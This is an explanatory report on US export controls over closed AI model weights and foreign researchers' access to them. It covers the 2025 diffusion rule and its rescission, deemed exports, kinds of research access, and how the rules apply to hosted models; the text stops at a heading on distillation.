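# Export controls and foreign researchers' access to controlled AI model weights

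## What is controlled, and who asks for access

Export controls are laws that restrict what may leave a country, who may receive it and for what purpose. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main controls on civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since January 2025, the US government has twice tried to bring advanced AI models under these rules. The first attempt was a general regulation known as the diffusion rule, which it has since rescinded. The second was a June 2026 letter that barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic.

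Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the inner workings of most of their strongest models private, but auditors, government testers and scholars in other countries sometimes need access to them. Whether a developer may grant that access depends a good deal on exactly what the researcher will receive.

### Weights, prompts and copies

A trained AI model is mostly a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and a separate design called the architecture fixes how a computer combines them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter, describes the two together as the entire working model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model plus a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. So someone who obtains only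 the weights gets the model without the company's filters. Any refusal behaviour learned in training remains in the weights, at least until the new holder trains it away.

Most people who use a model have no access to its weights. They send a prompt to the company's servers, where the model runs, and get an answer back. The company can record the exchange, refuse some requests, close the account or switch the model off for everyone.

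Someone with a copy of a model's weights does not depend on the developer for continued access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, change them, share them and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall them. That passage is about public release, but the same reasoning applies to a copy given to a single laboratory. The laboratory can duplicate the file exactly, and the developer cannot disable it remotely. A contract can require the laboratory to delete the file, but the developer will have trouble checking that it did.

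### How the EAR work

*Part 732* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets out the steps for using the regulations. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduces them to five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipients will do with it, and what else they do.

The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the rules cover nearly everything located in the United States, nearly everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from American technology. Unpublished weights that an American company trained in the United States therefore remain subject to the rules after they are moved to a server in Paris. The main exclusion is for published material, since software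 and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction generally fall outside the rules. The difficulty therefore lies with closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights.

The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is roughly research done for publication, but this exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a company gives a scientist to carry out the research. If a scholar plans to publish every finding about a closed model, the findings may well be uncontrolled while the model file remains controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* gives a parallel from biology, in which a university accepts a company's proprietary technology under a non-disclosure agreement and showing it to a foreign colleague may then require a licence.

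Items subject to the EAR often need no licence. To find out whether one is needed, the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and usually one or more reasons for control. Entry 6A007, for example, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks those reasons on a chart that lists countries along one side and reasons for control along the other. An X where they meet means that the exporter needs a licence for that country, unless a licence exception applies. Companies may classify items themselves or ask BIS to do it, but a company that misclassifies an item still needs any licence that the correct classification requires.

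Items that match no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these are often low-technology consumer goods, and in many cases they need no licence. But several prohibitions based on the user or the use apply to everything subject to the EAR, listed or not. They cover people whom BIS has denied export privileges, embargoed countries, and work on weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also write to one company and require a licence for a named item. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, and BIS used one against Anthropic's models.

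When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected refugee, and the term also covers organisations formed under foreign law.

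A company can make a deemed export without realising it, as New Focus of San Jose did. US Customs detained amplifiers that the company was shipping abroad without the required licences. While looking into that, the company discovered that two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee, all working in the United States, had been exposed to controlled manufacturing technology in their jobs. It had needed licences for them as well. Their nationality mattered because a company needs a deemed-export licence only where sending the same technology to the person's home country would need one. New Focus settled for $200,000, which BIS announced in April 2004, according to FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule*.

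A similar rule applies outside the United States. If a firm in one foreign country shows controlled American technology to an employee from another, that can be a deemed reexport. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that the firm is responsible for getting any licence before it shares the technology. These rules apply only if there is a "release" of technology, and it is disputed whether someone who only sends prompts to a model receives one.

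### Who asks, and what they need

Among foreigners, government testers are the best placed to get access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in spring 2026. The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore did not receive Mythos. Government testers want more access than ordinary customers have, and the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tooling and details of their safeguards.

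Britain's institute receives recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before launch under a voluntary arrangement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Anthropic did not explain why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so it would be a mistake to attribute the episode to export law.

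Private auditors tend to get less access than they ask for. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a proper audit checks a developer's safety claims against non-public evidence, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Much of this evidence does not involve weights, though some of it may itself be controlled technology. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get only a model's answers, and only for days. Two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for such models suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The paper also illustrates how international this work is, with five authors based in Cambridge,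 London, Brussels and Massachusetts.

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its output. The output alone is almost useless to them, because they need to see the numbers inside the model while it runs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued in part that studying the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, or drawing out dormant abilities, requires access beyond prompting.

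Scholars who study retired models make the smallest request, usually to run an old model again. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted the models named in the abstracts of biomedical papers. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models, and about 42% involved a model that its vendor had already retired by publication or was due to retire within two years. A third of the 172 papers using Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The study did not measure how many people had tried to rerun a study, so the 42% figure shows only how much work is exposed to model retirement. The number of scholars asking for access is probably much smaller.

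Retiring a model does not have to mean destroying it, although sometimes it seems to. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which collects samples of machine-written text, has none from the original GPT-3 and describes that model as "probably lost forever". Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An archived model is one that has been withdrawn from general use but whose weights are kept. Requests to such a model fail, and researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. It remains open to paying subscribers and, on request, to programmers, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models. Scholars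 have to ask for access to nearly every other archived model.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers may request four kinds of access. The familiar one is answers to prompts. The second is activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way from a prompt to an answer. The third is fine-tuning, which alters the weights by training the model further on material the researcher chooses. The fourth is a full copy of the weights file.

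| What the researcher gets | What it is good for | What leaves the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Testing behaviour, rerunning old studies | Text |
| Activations | Tracing how the model reaches an answer | Measurements of the model at work |
| Fine-tuning | Bringing out abilities that safety training hides | Often only the altered model's answers |
| Full copy | Any of the above, without asking again | The weights |

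The auditing literature sorts access into black-box (answers only), grey-box (some internal information) and white-box (everything). The term "white-box" can mislead in discussions of exports, because it doesn't necessarily mean having a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe white-box work through an interface, with the weights staying on the developer's servers, and also work on the developer's premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for a setup in which the evaluator can run any process on the model without copying its parameters. An interpretability researcher could in principle do almost everything in such a setup. The case for deep access is therefore much stronger than the case for handing over a copy, whose main advantage is that the developer cannot later withdraw access.

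Still, the distinction between examining a model and obtaining its weights is less clear than the table suggests, because someone who never downloads the weights can learn something about them. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal details of its architecture, and an evaluator with access to activations and gradients (figures showing how a small change to each weight would change the result) might reconstruct some of the weights. A developer can limit that risk by restricting what the interface returns.

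### A worked case

Suppose that a US developer holds an archived closed-weight model. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, three times the threshold that the diffusion rule used to pick out the most advanced models. The developer has never published the weights and no longer serves the model to customers. Three people ask to study it:

- a French citizen in Paris
- an Indian citizen who works for a British institute in London
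- a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence who lives in Boston

Each of them might be content with answers to prompts, or might want activations, fine-tuning or the whole file. Before replying, the developer has to work through these questions in order:

1. Are the weights on a control list?
2. Does the access that this person wants count as an export, a deemed export or a deemed reexport?
3. Who is the person in law, by citizenship, residence and employer, and what permission already exists or would the developer have to seek?
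4. Has the government restricted this particular model by letter?
5. Which arrangement would let the person do the study within those limits?
6. Does the law of the researcher's own country add anything?
7. How long will the answers hold, given that the developer may keep the weights for decades?

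## Checking whether the weights are on a control list

Almost no closed model's weights are on a control list now, because in November 2026 BIS rescinded the only rule that put advanced AI model weights as such on the Commerce Control List. The old rule is still worth understanding because it contains the US government's most careful attempt to define which weights are too sensitive to export freely, and because many summaries from January 2025 still describe it as current law.

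### What the 2025 entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Most of the diffusion rule concerned chips, but it also created a new list entry, ECCN 4E091, which covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters here are all the values the model learned in training. The E in the code stands for technology, so BIS was treating weights as technology, not software.

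The count included the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection. BIS gave an example calculation for a single layer of a network. If the layer has N weights, running one piece of data through it takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore requires 6N operations, and D pieces require 6ND.

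In a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The archived model in the worked case could have a trillion weights and have been trained on 50 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26.

BIS also tried to stop developers from staying under the threshold by training a small model on a large private model's output. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. So a small model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished output from a model with unpublished weights that had taken 9 × 10^25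 operations to train, would count as at least 1.3 × 10^26 and be on the list.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. BIS called it a reasonable proxy and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models, so a control would have achieved little. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the threshold at roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry was written for the next generation of models.

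### Open models and models built on them

The entry did not cover published weights, however many operations were used to train them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. One benefit it named was that small independent groups could study safety and trustworthiness. It made no similar allowance for independent researchers who wanted to study a closed model.

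Some closed models were also exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if they could download a stronger one. The entry used training operations as the test instead of comparing the models' abilities directly. The exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was not on the list.

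Suppose the estimate came to 2 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would not be controlled, even if its developer's secret methods made it better than every open model. The archived model, at 3 × 10^26, would stay on the list even if it performed worse than the open one. To give companies some certainty, BIS added that the estimate should not fall as training methods improved. A company could classify its own model using any guidance from BIS or any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

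Closed models built on open ones had a separate test. A company that trained a published model further kept the exemption unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. These figures come from the list entry, which was the legally binding text. BIS's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), another law firm's guide, gives 10^25 and 10%.

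Take an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. A company trains it for 3 × 10^25 more and keeps the result private:

1. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the main threshold.
2. A quarter of the total is 2.75 × 10^25. That is higher than 2.5 × 10^25, so it becomes the limit.
3. The extra training, at 3 × 10^25, is over the limit, and the exemption for derived models is lost.

The new model is therefore on the list, unless matching the best open model at the time would have taken more than 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

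The second step is ambiguous because the entry had two notes numbered 2. One defined training operations in general, which suggests a quarter of a model's training, but it was unclear whether that meant the new model or the original. The other exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which suggests a quarter of the estimate used there. Every reading gives the same answer in this example, but the answers can differ in other cases. If the open model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations and the company had added 2.6 × 10^25, the extra training would be within a quarter of the new total (2.9 × 10^25). But a quarter of the original model's training is only 2.25 × 10^25, so under that reading the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 would apply and the model would be on the list. A company in that position would have had good reason to ask BIS.

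### Who could receive listed weights

A company needed a licence to send listed weights to any country. How BIS treated the export depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. BIS named 18 foreign partners whose organisations it would treat favourably: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Lawyers called these partners and the United States the first tier. The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the second tier.

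For recipients headquartered outside the first tier, BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed a strong reason for approval. Second-tier countries therefore had barely better access to weights than China, although they had much better access to chips. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promised a presumption of approval for applications to send weights to first-tier destinations.

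Many first-tier recipients would not have needed to apply for a licence. BIS created a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for organisations with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the first tier. It was the only exception open to listed weights. These organisations could receive weights anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, so a French company's office in Mumbai could qualify. An Indian company's office in Paris could not, because its parent company was outside the first tier.

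The exception had storage conditions that few university laboratories could have met. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists them in full. The facility had to meet security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the facility needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country could not have unescorted access. BIS gave facilities until 15 January 2026 to comply.

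One condition, which would have mattered a good deal to interpretability researchers, required the facility to limit how fast data could leave through every interface to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the whole model within six months, the facility could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had secured against extraction. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so extracting it in six months would require about 127 kilobytes a second. A researcher recording activations from many layers at once could easily need more.

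### Employees and deemed exports

The weight control applied to some deemed exports, although a quick summary of the rule can suggest otherwise. According to the text in AGORA, BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports and deemed reexports only for "permanent regular employees" of organisations headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in the first tier, which includes the United States. Perkins Coie and WilmerHale both report this limit. BIS's introduction to the rule is looser and refers simply to persons employed by such organisations.

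Elsewhere in the EAR, the term broadly means people employed for at least a year, along with contractors who work full time and only for the organisation, under its direction. The exemption had no nationality test, so an Indian or Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a California developer could have worked with listed weights without a licence. A visiting scholar or an auditor hired for six weeks could not have relied on it.

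The waiver did not require the employer to be the one releasing the weights, so on its face it also covered a permanent employee of a British institute who examined them at the developer's offices in California. BIS seems to have had companies' own staff in mind and never had occasion to say whether it accepted the wider reading.

### Models trained abroad on American chips

The diffusion rule extended BIS's jurisdiction over foreign-made goods to model weights for the first time. If a developer outside the United States used advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR to train a model that met the 4E091 test, the weights became subject to the EAR too. They remained so even if the developer later fine-tuned the model on other chips.

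The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that nobody could train a model past 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. In practice, a French company that trained such a model in France on Nvidia hardware would have needed US permission to send the closed weights to a laboratory in Delhi. It could have sent them to a laboratory in London under the licence exception if that laboratory met the storage conditions.

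### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued for controlling weights because they are hard to produce and easy to transfer. Other parts of a model, such as its architecture, are often public or can be reverse engineered. But producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so a government or terrorist group that cannot train its own model has to get them from someone who has. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a company's safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can, and a single leak could be permanent. BIS worried mainly that models could help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also hoped that delaying the spread of the newest weights abroad would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections.

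This is a fairly strong argument for guarding copies of the best models, but a much weaker one for restricting other kinds of research access. BIS seems to have agreed, since it stated that the rule placed no new restrictions on customers' use of models through apps and programming interfaces.

Most of the public objections were about chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, argued that the rule would damage American competitiveness and covered technology already in wide use. Second-tier governments objected to caps on their purchases. Perkins Coie put the basic national quota at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips for 2025 to 2027. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were in the first tier, and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. When BIS abandoned the rule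 in May 2025, it adopted much of this criticism, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

These objections are weaker against the control on model weights. Few companies make their money selling copies of their best closed models, and foreign customers could still use the models remotely. Researchers at institutions in second-tier countries had the best grounds for complaint. An auditor at a university in Warsaw or Zurich faced a presumption of denial because of where the university was, with no exception for safety research. BIS would have taken good security into account when it reviewed the application, but a laboratory in Paris that met the storage conditions would not have had to apply. The rule's complexity was a problem for everybody. Perkins Coie thought it contained arguably the most complex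 export controls that BIS had ever issued.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Many articles date the rescission itself to that month, although BIS had only announced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and said that a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement would follow.

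An announcement of this kind does not remove a regulation. The Federal Register's record of the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), lists a planned follow-up titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but the formal rescission took another 18 months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) rescinds the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule and states that the agency never enforced them. It is an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and it was published and took effect on 19 November 2026.

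For those 18 months, a company that sent listed weights to India without a licence would have broken a regulation that officials had promised not to enforce. The chance of a penalty was small, but the government could have started enforcing the regulation without issuing a new rule. The company might also have breached any promise to a customer or insurer that it would comply with all export regulations.

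BIS does not mention ECCN 4E091 by name in its summary of the November rule. It describes removing the worldwide licence requirement "and other regulatory changes" that the diffusion rule had made, and the November rule amends the part of the EAR that contains the control list. The 4E091 entry was one of those changes, so it was presumably removed too. A developer about to send a file abroad should still check the current public list, which takes a few minutes.

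### The new control on remote computing power

The November 2026 rule also created new restrictions. The remote access in its title is access to computing power, not to models. A company in China that cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent time on them in a data centre in another country and use them to train its own models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

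A data centre that starts supplying such customers after receiving its chips must get a licence. A data centre that was already supplying them has 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Separately, it now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file certain reports.

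The control applies to chips and does not put model weights back on a control list. It depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on the user's nationality. It could still affect researchers indirectly. For example, a foreign data centre might refuse to rent hardware to a Chinese company's laboratory that wanted to run a large open model.

Under Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence", which matters when searching recent US rules. In the November rule, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip. SI does not imply a system more capable than people, which is what AI researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

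### What still applies to unlisted weights

With 4E091 gone, a general-purpose closed model will normally fall into the residual class, EAR99, but the developer should check the rest of the list first. Many entries cover technology for making or developing particular controlled goods. A company that had trained a model on proprietary designs for missile guidance or advanced lasers could not safely assume that the weights contained no such technology. An ordinary chatbot or coding model is much less likely to raise this problem.

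EAR99 weights don't need a licence on the basis of the control list, but controls on users and uses still apply. Besides the embargoes and weapons rules that cover everything subject to the EAR, the developer has to check the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that can receive some or all American items only under a licence. Several Chinese universities are on it. Other controls cover exports to the military-intelligence services of certain countries. A developer could therefore send EAR99 weights to most foreign universities without a licence, but could break the law by sending the same file to a university on the Entity List without one.

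Published weights are almost entirely excluded from the EAR. Posting them on a website for anyone to download and share would qualify as publication. Offering them to laboratories under a confidentiality agreement does not, even if a hundred laboratories can get a copy. WilmerHale noted that a model commonly described as open might fail the test, depending on its licence. A developer that lets people download the weights but forbids them to share them should not count on the exclusion.

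While the diffusion rule was on the books, this exclusion meant that a developer needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused, to give a closed model's weights to one trusted auditor in Delhi, but needed none to post the same weights on the internet for anyone to download. BIS justified the exclusion on the ground that open models were then less capable than closed ones, and it promised to keep monitoring the risks. That makes sense as a judgement about the models of January 2025, but it is hard to defend as a general principle, because publication makes the weights available to every recipient the licensing system exists to exclude.

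### Could the government require a licence to publish weights?

The obvious way to close this gap would be to require a licence for publication too. Any such rule would face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before publishing, known as prior restraints.

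The nearest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who began the dispute as a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting but narrower ruling in 2000. The appeals court there held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government has more room to regulate code than prose because code also makes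 computers do things.

Philip Karn, an engineer, had less success. The government let him export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code on it, and in 1996 a federal judge upheld the decision.

People who think the Constitution protects weights can point out that weights are information, that scientists publish them so others can test and build on their work, and that requiring a licence to publish them would be much like the system Bernstein challenged. The main difficulty is that Junger's argument depended on people reading and writing source code, and nobody writes a trillion weights or reads them to learn what the author thinks. Interpretability researchers do study weights, but roughly the way a biologist studies a cell. A court could accept that weights have some protection and still uphold a control aimed at what the model does.

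The encryption cases do not settle whether controls on published weights would violate free speech protections, and BIS avoided the question in 2025 by leaving those weights uncontrolled. Free speech is a weaker objection to controls on closed weights, because a developer that sends a confidential file to one laboratory isn't trying to address the public. A licence requirement for that transfer looks more like ordinary trade regulation.

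### The archived model and the three researchers

If the developer did not build the archived model on an open one, the model would have been on the list under the 2025 rule, unless matching the best open model of the day would have taken more than 3 × 10^26 operations. The table assumes that the model was on the list, BIS was enforcing the rule, and each researcher wanted a full copy of the weights.

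| Researcher | Under the 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French citizen in Paris | No licence needed if the copy went to a first-tier organisation that met the storage conditions; otherwise an application, with approval likely | No licence needed on account of the list |
| Indian citizen at a British institute in London | The same conditions for the institute, and no further licence for a permanent employee | No licence needed on account of the list |
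| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence in Boston | No licence needed, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person and the copy stays in the country | No licence needed, for the same reason |

The French researcher would have had the most trouble if working alone, because BIS wrote the licence exception for organisations with a headquarters, and a private individual with a laptop could not have met the storage conditions. The Indian researcher's citizenship would have made no difference if the researcher had a permanent post at the institute, but a short visiting fellowship would have fallen outside the exemption, and the release would have needed separate permission.

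Today the developer can treat the archived model as EAR99 if it finds no other entry that fits. It still has to check the French researcher's employer and the British institute against the Entity List, and ask both researchers what they plan to do with the model.

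## Deciding whether the access counts as an export

A developer can share EAR99 weights with most foreign researchers without a licence, but whether their access is an export still matters because most of the remaining controls apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. If BIS added a foreign university to the Entity List, or sent the developer a letter about the archived model, the developer would need a licence to export the weights to people there, but not for access that falls outside the definition of an export. Lawyers have argued about what that definition covers since June 2026, when the Commerce Department treated the mere use of two Anthropic models as an export.

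### What the definitions cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines two main kinds of export. The first is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. The second, the deemed export, is limited to technology and source code, "but not object code". The rest of the definition deals with spacecraft and goods in transit.

Source code is a program as programmers write it, and object code is the version a computer runs, which people can hardly read. A company in California can give a foreign employee the object code of a controlled program to run without making a deemed export, although it might need a licence to show the same employee the source code. This distinction predates the present wording. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limited deemed exports to technology and source code, while its rule for releases in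 foreign countries covered software generally. Emailing either form to another country is still an export.

Section 734.15 of the EAR defines two kinds of release. In the first, a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code. In the second, someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person, orally or in writing. Technology means, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

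Whether access counts as a release depends largely on whether it "reveals" the technology. When BIS adopted these definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter relies heavily on these statements. A foreign engineer who walks past a machine on a factory tour has probably learned nothing controlled, but one who studies it for an afternoon and works out how to build it may well have learned controlled technology.

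### Sending the weights or letting someone read them

Sending a copy of the weights abroad is clearly an export. This is true whether the weights are technology or software, because this part of the definition covers any item. Carrying them to Paris on a laptop is also an export, as is copying them to a data centre in Frankfurt, even if only the developer's own staff will use them there.

Encrypted files are an exception. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the conditions. The file must be unclassified, the sender must encrypt it end to end to a US government standard or something equally effective, and nobody may intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A developer that meets these conditions exports the file only when it gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in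 the United States, the means to access it, such as a password or decryption key. The exception is useful for keeping a backup of an archived model overseas, but much less useful for running the model there, since a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Letting a foreign researcher read the weight files inside the United States is a deemed export if the weights are technology, which they probably are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay also says that access to them is probably a release of technology. BIS took the same view when it created ECCN 4E091. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule removed that entry, so the control list no longer shows whether weights in general are technology.

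A developer should assume that model weights count as technology. Weights are numbers that a program needs in order to run the model, rather than instructions, so they fit the definition of technology quite well. The best argument against this is that weights resemble object code, because machines run them and people cannot read them. If they were object code, showing them to a foreign visitor in California would not be a deemed export. But the resemblance is fairly superficial, because programmers produce object code by translating source code that somebody wrote, and nobody writes a source version of the weights.

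Looking at a weight file is not always a release. At ten numbers a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to read a trillion weights, so a glance at a screenful reveals almost nothing. A researcher who loads the whole file into an analysis program can learn much more. A visitor whose office computer could open the file, but who never opens it, has only potential access. Before relying on that, the developer would want good access logs showing that the visitor never opened the file.

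### Prompts and the advisory opinions

BIS dealt with a similar question about ordinary software long before chatbots were common. It published three advisory opinions, which are its answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. Latham & Watkins summarises them:

- In 2009, BIS concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create controlled data and sends the data abroad.
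- In 2011, it concluded that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who have access to customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use a program in the cloud is not an export of the program, provided they do not download it.

The 2014 opinion is the most useful to AI developers because someone who prompts a hosted model is using software on another company's computer without downloading the software or the weights. The other two opinions give less support than lawyers sometimes suggest when they cite all three together. They relieve a hosting company of responsibility for its customers' data, whereas an AI developer owns the weights and chooses who may use them.

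According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS's traditional position is that there is no export if a company keeps the software on a US server and the foreign user cannot download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A person who gets only answers from a model meets these conditions, unless an answer contains controlled technology.

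The opinions do not bind BIS in the way a regulation would. Each depends on the facts one company described, and BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. Still, Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with allowing the online software industry to grow quickly. American courts also dislike abrupt changes in how an agency interprets a rule that people have relied on. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of a regulation if that reading creates unfair surprise.

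The June 2026 letter departed from all this. According to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it treated remote access to a model as a release, which Commerce had never done before. A second letter on 26 June took the same approach. Its main sentence, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), waived the licence requirement for exports of Mythos 5, "including deemed exports and reexports", to certain organisations and their foreign employees. Those employees were going to use the model without taking its weights, so the waiver makes sense only if using a model can be an export. Yet the three opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

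### Is distillation a release?

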